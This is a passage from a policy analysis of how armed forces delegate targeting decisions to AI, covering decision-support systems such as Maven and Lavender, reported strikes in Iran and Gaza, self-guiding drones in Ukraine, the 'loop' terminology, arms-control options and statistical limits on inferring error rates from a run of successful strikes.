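# Delegating Military Decisions to AI, and Whether Arms Control Can Limit It

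## What it means to delegate a military decision to a machine

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance footage, find and rank targets, match weapons to them and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Delegating a decision to a machine means letting it decide something that a person with authority would otherwise decide. A government can do this openly by changing a rule, but an officer can also do it without a rule change, by approving whatever the software proposes without checking it.

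For about a decade, diplomats concentrated on weapons that choose their own targets. Since 2023, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the discussion has widened to AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis. Both topics raise the suspicion that if machines do well in one war, commanders will come to trust them and delegate the next decision more easily, perhaps eventually including decisions about nuclear weapons. That suspicion may be wrong. Testing it, and asking whether states could agree on limits beforehand, requires being clear about which decision is at stake and who or what makes it.

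### One strike, step by step

American doctrine for targets that appear at short notice has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018) lists the inputs and required outputs of each step. Suppose a surveillance drone detects a lorry that may carry a rocket launcher.

In the find step, analysts decide whether to treat the detected lorry as a potential target, pass it to slower, planned targeting, keep watching it, or discard the detection. In the fix step, they focus sensors on the lorry to confirm its identity and exact location, and estimate how long it will stay exposed. They then track it, and if the sensors lose it, staff have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. Most of the judgment happens in the target step. Staff check whether attacking the lorry would comply with the commander's guidance, the law of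 war and the rules of engagement, estimate the harm to people nearby, choose a weapon, and send a recommendation to whoever has authority to approve it. Once ordered to attack, the crew confirm the identification and fire. Analysts then assess the damage and may recommend a second strike.

A machine can fill any of three roles at each of these points. The table shows what each role could look like in the lorry example, and is not a list of systems in service.

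| Step | Machine advises | Machine acts under supervision | Machine acts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find | Flags the lorry for an analyst | Turns sensors toward it while an analyst watches | Searches an area and picks out candidates unwatched |
| Fix and track | Suggests an identity and coordinates | Follows the lorry; an operator can redirect it | Confirms the identity and follows the lorry without a radio link |
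| Target | Ranks the lorry, proposes a weapon, estimates civilian harm | Prepares the strike unless an officer objects | Accepts target and weapon with no officer's approval |
| Engage | Recommends when to fire | Fires unless an operator stops it | Attacks with nobody able to stop it |
| Assess | Estimates damage from images | Prepares a second strike, subject to veto | Attacks again on its own estimate |

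Several programs together can cover most of the sequence. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a U.S. Army lawyer's critique of the usual vocabulary, describes three that the Army tested in 2020. TITAN compiled data from many sensors, Prometheus recognised threats in that data and produced coordinates, and FIRESTORM paired the targets with weapons. An officer at the end of such a chain still decides whether to approve the strike, but the software has already chosen the target from the possible ones and selected the evidence presented with it.

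Militaries made such decisions in haste before they used AI. The 2018 manual allows a "much abbreviated" approval process when the aircraft that detects a target can also attack it, and it advises commanders facing fleeting targets to decide as much as possible in advance. It is therefore often fair to compare a machine with a hurried staff following instructions written earlier.

### Recommending a target and attacking one

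A decision-support system analyses data and recommends an action, which a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two by what they do, how they affect the decision to use force and where in the targeting cycle they operate.

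Israel's Gospel, which recommends bombing targets to human analysts, belongs to the first kind. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars by the early 1990s, belongs to the second, at least on the American definition. The two kinds differ in what the user can know before an attack. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), an autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors match something to a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. Someone reviewing a recommendation can at least look at the particular building or lorry first.

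Some weapons take over only part of the task from their operators. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) distinguishes weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement from those that need autonomy only for the "last mile", for instance because they lose contact with their operators. A loitering munition that keeps chasing a vehicle after its radio link fails is steering itself, but its operator chose the target.

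*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sorts military AI by whether it takes part directly in lethal force and by how much authority it takes from people. Both dimensions matter, because software that recommends bombing targets scores high on the first and low on the second. The paper's survey of 9,000 people in nine countries found that fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Regulation has likewise concentrated on weapons. The ICRC accepts decision-support tools if they support human decisions rather than replace them, and thinks they may even reduce civilian harm. The law is looser. CNN reported in 2026 that it makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in the process leading to them.

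### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand for the human role is "the loop". When a human is in the loop, each attack needs a person's approval. A human on the loop can stop an attack but doesn't have to approve it first. When humans are out of the loop, they neither approve attacks nor stop them.

The Pentagon defines its categories differently. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which are designed to let an operator step in and end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may still track, identify and prioritise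 them, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) matches semi-autonomous weapons roughly to "in the loop" and operator-supervised ones to "on the loop". The match is loose because the classification depends on what counts as selecting a target. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile sent after one column is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile sent after any tank of that model is autonomous. The article also considers a drone swarm launched at a column that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, the definition doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

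The idea of a loop has a similar weakness, since people can define the loop broadly or narrowly. In DiNapoli's example of adaptive cruise control, a driver who sets the speed and steers is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping distance from the car ahead. The American jurist James Baker argues that a human is always in the loop, because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy it. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, counts a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop, so he and Baker could classify the same aircraft differently.

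A military can reserve a decision for humans even when a weapon is able to make it, so a weapon's technical ability does not determine its category. Just Security reports that the Altius drone, made by the American firm Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still had to approve each engagement.

Directive 3000.09 does not ban any class of autonomous weapon, but it requires senior officials to approve most of them twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain non-lethal systems and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive covers only weapons, so it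 does not apply to software that recommends targets unless someone builds that software into a weapon. It did not cover any of the three programs from the 2020 test.

### Delegation by rule and delegation in practice

Formal delegation is recorded in documents such as military doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that a human operator initiates each action under the existing procedures, while the new text foresees AI starting some steps under a human supervisor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. These statements can both be true, because on this account the change moves people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for parts of the process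 but does not change who gives final approval.

A military can delegate a decision in practice without any document saying so. The U.S. Army's C-RAM gun shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A human operator certifies the target, but has so little time that a former operator described the job as pressing a button to authorise what the weapon then does. A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander in much the same position, who has ninety seconds to decide on target recommendations and is answerable for them, but had no part in building or reviewing the software that produced them and can audit it only in part. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in 2026 that "AI is not making lethal decisions," he was describing the formal arrangement. His statement does not establish how much humans check the AI's output before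 approving it.

Practical delegation is hard to detect from outside. A reviewer who approves 99 of every 100 recommendations may have stopped reading them, or the recommendations may be good. To tell which, one would need to know how long reviewers take, what independent evidence they consult and, most usefully, whether they catch bad recommendations. Armed forces rarely publish this information.

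### Two standards for the human part

Because human involvement in a decision can be minimal, governments and campaigners have looked for a standard for its quality. The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not specify a level. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, since the right level depends on the weapon, the time available and the surroundings. That flexibility is reasonable, but it also leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate for its own weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law, approved in committee that June, that would make the standard more specific by requiring supervision by human operators, a means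 of stopping the system, and records of how it selected its targets.

The rival standard is meaningful human control, which requires people to understand, direct and be able to stop a use of force, not just formally approve it. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to international talks in 2014, using the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. Everyone agrees that this person lacks control, but states have not agreed on what control would require. The United States has repeatedly rejected the term.

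The proposals DiNapoli collects differ in substance. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, asks for full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort. The ICRC stresses predictability, supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the area and the duration. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks for informed decisions, tested weapons and trained operators, but does not require the power to intervene. DiNapoli does not require it either, and calls control meaningful if a human can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes, including through design and testing before use.

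These definitions give different results for C-RAM in its fully automatic mode. It fails the robot arms control group's test because nobody has time to deliberate, but passes DiNapoli's because engineers decided beforehand what an incoming shell looks like. The difference depends on whether judgment exercised in advance counts as control over a later attack. It plausibly does for a mortar round, which can be identified by its trajectory. A lorry is a harder case because whether it is a target may depend on who climbed into it that morning, which no engineer could have tested for.

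### The parts of a nuclear decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold nuclear use. The decision has five parts. Satellites and radars give warning. Officers assess whether the signals show a real attack, a test or a fault. Advisers present the leader with options. The leader authorises one or none. Crews verify and carry out any order.

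Rules that sound alike cover different parts of a nuclear decision. A 2024 White House framework barred agencies from using AI to take people out of the loop in actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the rule to assessment and advice, and perhaps to warning. The 2026 Senate draft would prohibit AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon," which covers little beyond authorisation. Liang notes that it omits a ban on AI in nuclear targeting that a separate bill proposed. A president with sole authority to launch could still have only minutes to choose among options that software had drawn up, based on a warning that software had assessed.

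### What arms control covers

Arms control includes several kinds of restraint, which differ mainly in how hard they are for a state to abandon. Binding treaties create legal duties. Examples are the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons and decide by consensus, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires its members to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never joined that protocol and reviews its weapons as a matter of policy, which a later administration could change on its own. Directive 3000.09 is also policy, and the White House ordered a revision of it in June 2026.

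Political pledges put a government's reputation at stake but create no legal duty. SIPRI (2025), in its work on AI and nuclear risk, cites examples including a 2022 paper by France, Britain and the United States and the outcome of a November 2024 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of tests and exchanges of information, make it less likely that one side misreads the other, but they don't limit weapons. Informal norms may be unwritten. For example, no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though no treaty binding the nuclear powers forbids it outright.

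Any of these can work as an advance ban, an agreement that prohibits or limits a weapon or practice before it is in wide use. Verification, the means by which parties check that the others comply, is difficult when the agreement limits delegation. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a drone waits for approval before it attacks may depend on a software setting, and whether an officer reads a recommendation before signing it depends on the officer.

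### The claim, link by link

The suspicion that success breeds delegation is really a chain of five claims, and each can fail separately.

For delegation to begin, AI must have brought a military advantage that commanders noticed and credited to it. The claim that it did is weaker if air superiority or good intelligence would have produced the same results anyway, or if the machines' errors drew as much notice as their hits.

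Success then has to make officers more confident in the system. Automation bias would lead them to rely on its output more than its accuracy warrants, while algorithm aversion would lead them to reject its correct advice in favour of their own judgment. Evidence that officers stay wary after a run of successes, or abandon a system after one bad strike, would count against the link between success and confidence.

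Next, people who trust the system check it less. Steady review times and steady detection of planted errors would be evidence against this. So would finding that review was minimal from the start because there were few staff or they had little time, since trust would not then explain it. If people reduce their checks only as far as the system's measured accuracy justifies, they are reviewing less, but this is hardly a failure of judgment.

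Changed authority means that the formal rules follow the habit. The timing of a rule change and the reasons given for it help show whether this happened. A representative of the U.S. Joint Chiefs told Bloomberg that the 2026 targeting doctrine drew on lessons from several operations, which fits the chain, but also that the work had taken years, which fits a slower bureaucratic cause. Other pressures can produce the same change. An armed force facing jammers has reason to want a weapon that works without a radio link, whether or not it trusts the software. Russia's V2U drone is such a weapon, and according to Ukrainian intelligence it can select and attack targets by itself. If rules grew stricter after a successful campaign, that would be strong evidence against the link between habit and formal authority.

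The last possibility is nuclear spillover, in which officials extend their trust in machines from conventional strikes to nuclear warning, assessment or launch. Nuclear programmes that cite conventional results as their justification would be evidence of spillover. Evidence against it would include nuclear forces that kept separate rules and testing while delegation grew elsewhere, or governments that tightened their nuclear commitments while loosening their conventional ones.

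## What military AI has achieved in recent wars

Most of the successes that commanders might credit to AI come from three recent wars: the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Israel's war in Gaza, and the war in Ukraine. In Iran and Gaza, software recommended targets. In Ukraine, the best-known advance is a small drone that steers itself for the last part of its flight. The American system has the most figures available, but nearly all of them come from the Pentagon, the White House or people who worked on the system.

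### How the Maven Smart System works

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalls that before his staff had AI tools, they spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

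The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds, grew out of that project. It combines data on one map, including drone video, satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects each identification.

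From there the user can select the target and ask how to attack it. A ranking algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Maven is a decision-support system that covers every step from finding a target to assessing the damage.

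Large language models were a late addition to Maven. Palantir added Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, near the end of 2024. According to CSIS, analysts can ask such models questions in ordinary English, and the models can suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. They also help with paperwork, such as checking which intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

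Accounts differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can ask the combined system for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a strike. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* describes a smaller role, in which Claude coordinates Maven's other components but does not itself recommend targets. In that account, Maven would still work without Claude but would require more manual steps. The article's description of Maven's internal workings is somewhat speculative, by its own account, and Central Command has not published a description.

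People still have to approve the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and when. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post, whose reporting appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, that someone usually nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, typically a three-star officer, approves it. CSIS thinks Maven can speed this up without any loss of rigour. That may be right, but its evidence is only about speed.

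### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Maven's most quoted result comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 staff, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell.

This is strong evidence that the software saves labour, even if one discounts it heavily for other differences between the two cells. The older cell was fighting a war, and the newer one had the benefit of two decades of improvements in sensors and communications. The comparison also counts only the people in the cell. It leaves out analysts elsewhere who maintain the accuracy of the underlying databases, which a cell of 20 needs as much as a cell of 2,000 did.

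Other speed figures have weaker support. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces Maven's computer-vision models, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. CSIS repeats the claim without saying how anyone measured it.

Soldiers' use of Maven has grown quickly. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers about 80,000 users by May 2026. NATO bought its own version in 2025. Growth on this scale suggests that many commanders think Maven helps them, although people can also adopt software because they are told to.

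### The campaign against Iran

The war with Iran was Maven's first test in a large air campaign. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, likewise finds that no earlier American campaign in modern times carried out precision strikes at this rate. American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and on 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000.

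American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, but averaged about 460 a day over the first twelve days and fewer than 300 a day over the next 26. A falling rate is normal, since the easy fixed targets go first and stocks of missiles run down. But the first-day targets also came largely from a list built up in advance. The United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades. Before the attack, according to the Israeli military, the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites, and planners added hundreds more in the final weeks. Maven helped build and rank the list, and two people familiar with its use told the Washington Post that it had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Nobody has published an estimate of how many targets the same forces could have hit on the first day with the old tools and the old lists.

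It is also unclear what counts as a target. The White House listed more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, together fewer than 5,000 of the 13,000. In May Cooper told senators that his forces had used 13,629 munitions, barely more than one for each target on the White House's count. The two totals probably cover different things. For instance, one building with two aim points might count as two targets. The weapons may also have been efficient enough that forces needed only about one per target, but this seems less likely.

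The White House maintained that every target was a legitimate military one. Reporters soon documented wrecked civilian sites, and the worst destruction happened on the first morning.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, as parents were arriving to collect their children. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Iranian state media first reported at least 175 dead, and later 168 children and 14 adults. In a July letter to the Pentagon, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that this was the American military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991 if the reported toll of at least 175 was true. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer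 (2026) still could not find a complete list of the dead or a firm count of the missiles.

The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a wall between the building and the base from 2015, and separate entrances by early 2016. By 2017, a play area was visible on Google Earth. The American target database, which the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains, still listed the building as part of the base.

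One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Other staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual typing, and its automated replacement is years late. A separate letter from the U.S. Senate asked why the military had kept revalidating the school as a target after the analyst raised concerns.

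The mistake could still have been caught. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the databases carried warnings that information on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, but it is not known whether Central Command ordered it.

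Officials first addressed AI's role on 11 March, when they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. They blamed human error of a kind common in war. RUSI agreed that the fault was human, but thought AI tools "were almost certainly involved" in tracking the target, modelling the strike or matching a weapon to it.

That answer changed in September, when Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased internal review, citing officials involved in it. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The Pentagon had not published the review by mid-October, when Bloomberg reported that it had been almost finished for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would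 not appear before the midterm elections on 3 November. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but the State Department dismissed the mission's report as not credible.

"Overreliance on AI" could mean several things. Maven may have proposed the school as a target based on the faulty record, and staff may have accepted the proposal. Or people may have put the school on a target list years earlier, with Maven only ranking it and supplying coordinates. One former senior official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that Maven was to blame. A third possibility is that staff treated the school's place on Maven's ranked list as a sign that someone had checked the intelligence. Erfan's account suggests this, since it describes investigators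 faulting the use of AI for work that once took analysts hours.

Only that last version is clearly a case of delegation. In CNN's account, the commanders knew the data was old and went ahead because they were in a hurry, which they could have done with a paper list. The two accounts are compatible, and the full review might show how much each problem contributed. On present evidence, haste and a neglected database explain most of what went wrong, and AI made it possible to act very quickly on the bad entry along with a thousand others.

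Some experts concluded that the military should automate more. Targeting specialists told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. This check would probably have flagged the school. The Pentagon announced a new programme of AI agents after the report came out. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, instead said there was no excuse for a command that did not verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, so that by 2017 he could hardly find people to do it.

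### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's military used AI to produce targets in bulk before the Americans did. One of its systems, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to bomb. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 its new system produced 100 in a day. Like the American totals, these figures count targets produced. The air force attacked half of the 100, but the figures don't show whether analysts rejected the rest or the air force ran out of time.

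A second system, Lavender, rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, according to six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. The Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews with the officers in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people at its peak. One recalled spending 20 seconds on each name before approving it, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

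The same article reports an error rate, which is rare. According to the officers, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that it had identified the person's affiliation correctly in about 90 per cent of cases. After that, the army let its officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, some 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. That figure doesn't include relatives and neighbours whom a bomb would also kill. Commanders decided how many of those deaths to accept, and the officers said they allowed 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the early weeks.

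This account comes closest of any on record from these wars to the suspected chain of events, because a lighter review followed a measured success. But the officers said they were also under constant pressure to supply more targets, so the army might have cut the checks anyway.

The Israeli military rejects the account. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denies using AI to identify militants, and requires analysts to examine each target independently. In a statement quoted in Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026), it describes its information systems as "merely tools for analysts". The Guardian later found a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a machine-learning tool that had helped to find Hamas commanders in 2021. This seems to contradict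 the military's denial. But the officer, like the military, insisted that people made the decisions. Neither the military nor its critics have published the review records that could settle the matter.

### Self-guiding drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI has been useful because attack drones can lose the radio link to their pilots. Much of the fighting there depends on cheap drones that pilots steer by live video. Jammers cut the link, often just as a drone nears its target, and hills or buildings can block the signal when a drone flies low.

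Terminal guidance is a way round this. While the link works, the pilot marks a vehicle or a dugout on the screen. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres, even if the pilot can no longer see anything. The pilot still chooses the target but can no longer call the drone off once the link is gone.

The most quoted hit rates for drones come from a CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (Bondar, 2025). It puts the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for manually flown drones and 70 to 80 per cent for drones with autonomous navigation. With autonomous navigation, one or two drones can do a job that used to take eight or nine.

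The size of this gain depends on the baseline. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a Ukrainian drone team as an international volunteer in late 2024 and early 2025, tracked its sorties and published the results in War on the Rocks. His team flew by hand and hit the intended target in 43 per cent of sorties, or 20 to 30 per cent if one includes missions that the team called off before launch. A success rate of 75 per cent is five times a baseline of 15 per cent, but less than double one of 43 per cent. Both baselines could be accurate, because jamming, weather, pilots and targets differ so much along the front. Neither source tests both kinds of drone against similar targets under the same jamming, as a fair comparison would require.

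The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group that tracks the front daily, concluded in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) that neither Russia nor Ukraine had managed to field AI drones in large numbers, and that both were relying on simpler machine vision in the meantime. Even with a high hit rate, AI drones would not have changed the war much by then, because they made up only a small share of flights.

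Both armies also counter jamming without AI. They fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind them. Jammers cannot block the signal in the fibre, so a person can steer the drone all the way to impact. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, so terminal guidance is still useful. But the success of fibre drones shows that the armies wanted drones that kept working under jamming, and that automating the steering was only one way to get them.

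Ukraine also uses AI behind the front, much as the Americans use Maven. Its deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams a month and put the targets it found on a map. The figure measures only how much video the AI processed. One Ukrainian drone developer linked the two wars, telling Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the Minab strike had exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare.

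### What the figures count

Almost all of these numbers describe speed, volume or staff saved. Armed forces routinely collect them because the software logs every target and commanders know how many people they employ. The Ukrainian hit rates also show how often weapons reached their targets, but someone has to investigate after a strike to learn whether the target was the right one.

Cooper told senators in May that there was one active civilian casualty investigation in the Iran war, into Minab, out of 13,629 munitions. The number is so low mostly because few people are investigating, so it is a poor measure of the error rate. The Intercept (2026) reports that Central Command has cut its civilian harm team from ten people to one, and an official there spoke of hundreds of Iranian cases still waiting.

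The military's own checks on its strikes have also weakened. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency would normally review all the imagery and intelligence to establish what happened and what the strike achieved. Cohen's sources told CNN that nobody had ordered such a review for Minab as of early July, while a U.S. official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace it. A year earlier, the agency's review of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites found that they had not "obliterated" Iran's capabilities, contrary to President Trump's claim. The administration later fired the agency's director, and Cohen's sources believed that leaders did not want a repeat. Officers who know this history have some reason to report how many targets they hit and to avoid assessing what the strikes achieved.

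Success in a war as a whole is the hardest result to attribute to software, and the United States has had little such success in Iran. The strikes of the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months later his son led the country, Iranian forces were still attacking American bases, and few tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what their programmers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argued that the problem was leaders who had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and were surprised when the war went on.

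## What a run of successes can and cannot prove

If an armed force did investigate its strikes properly and found no mistakes in the first 1,000, its commanders would have a decent argument for letting the software do more. The strength of that argument depends on how high the true error rate could still be, which a simple formula gives.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest failure rate still reasonably plausible after n uses without a failure. This bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had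 not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure. They credit it to the biostatistician James Hanley and apply it when n is above 30.

After 1,000 strikes without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.3 per cent. A system with that error rate would produce such a run about one time in twenty. Over 13,000 strikes, roughly the White House's count for Iran, it would make about 39 errors.

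The true rate may well be lower. Someone who began by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.1 per cent after the 1,000 strikes without an error, or 13 errors in 13,000 strikes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against relying on upper bounds at all, because such caution can lead to worse decisions later, and recommends starting from whatever people already know about the system. This knowledge can raise the estimate as well as lower it. For example, a planner who had read the warnings about outdated entries in the American target database should have started from a higher rate than one who had not.

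The rule is also too cautious when the bounds for several parts are added together. If engineers test a sensor, a database and a weapon separately, with 1,000 clean trials each, the three bounds of 0.3 per cent add up to 0.9 per cent, but it is unlikely that all three parts are as bad as their records allow. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this flaw and notes that the rule is awkward to use once a failure has occurred.

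### Why wartime records look better than they are

Many strikes in a war depend on the same satellite images, database or software version, so one fault can affect them all, and they can't be counted as independent trials. If 1,000 strikes fall into 50 batches of 20, and a fault would spoil either a whole batch or none of it, there are only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is 6 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent. Real campaigns lie somewhere between full independence and this case. Repeated checks have the same problem. Staff reviewed the Minab school several times, but if each reviewer began from the same outdated entry, the later reviews added little to the first.

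Unrecorded errors can distort the result even more. If investigators find only one error in ten, 1,000 strikes with no recorded error are compatible with a true error rate of 3 per cent, which would mean 390 errors in 13,000 strikes. With one recorded error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n, so a planner who took Minab as the only error in Iran would conclude that the whole campaign had at most about five. Some cases in Central Command's reported backlog may not be mistakes, but the formula is useless on data this incomplete.

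People may also record fewer errors just when they are making more. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by the business professor Peter Madsen on two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were less likely to report near misses when the agency's safety climate was poor, and reporting improved when managers put safety ahead of other goals. An armed force in a hurry could likewise have a falling error count because its staff had become less likely to report errors.

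A record built on one mix of targets may not hold for another. Suppose that some software never errs on buildings that analysts have watched for years but misidentifies 5 per cent of moving vehicles. In a campaign of 1,000 strikes that includes only 20 vehicles, it has a 36 per cent chance of a perfect record. If half the targets in the next war are vehicles, its error rate will be 2.5 per cent, about eight times the upper bound inferred from that record. The first day over Iran, with its prepared target list, resembled the campaign with few vehicles.

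An enemy will try to give the system a harder mix of cases by moving launchers, building decoys and jamming. Weak opponents can do less of this than strong ones, so beating them is a poor test. Even a strong opponent needs time to adapt, so a new system's results in its first months tend to overstate how well it will perform later.

### Alarms for events that almost never happen

A system that detects rare events can be extremely accurate and still be wrong most times it raises the alarm. The numbers in the following example are invented to illustrate this.

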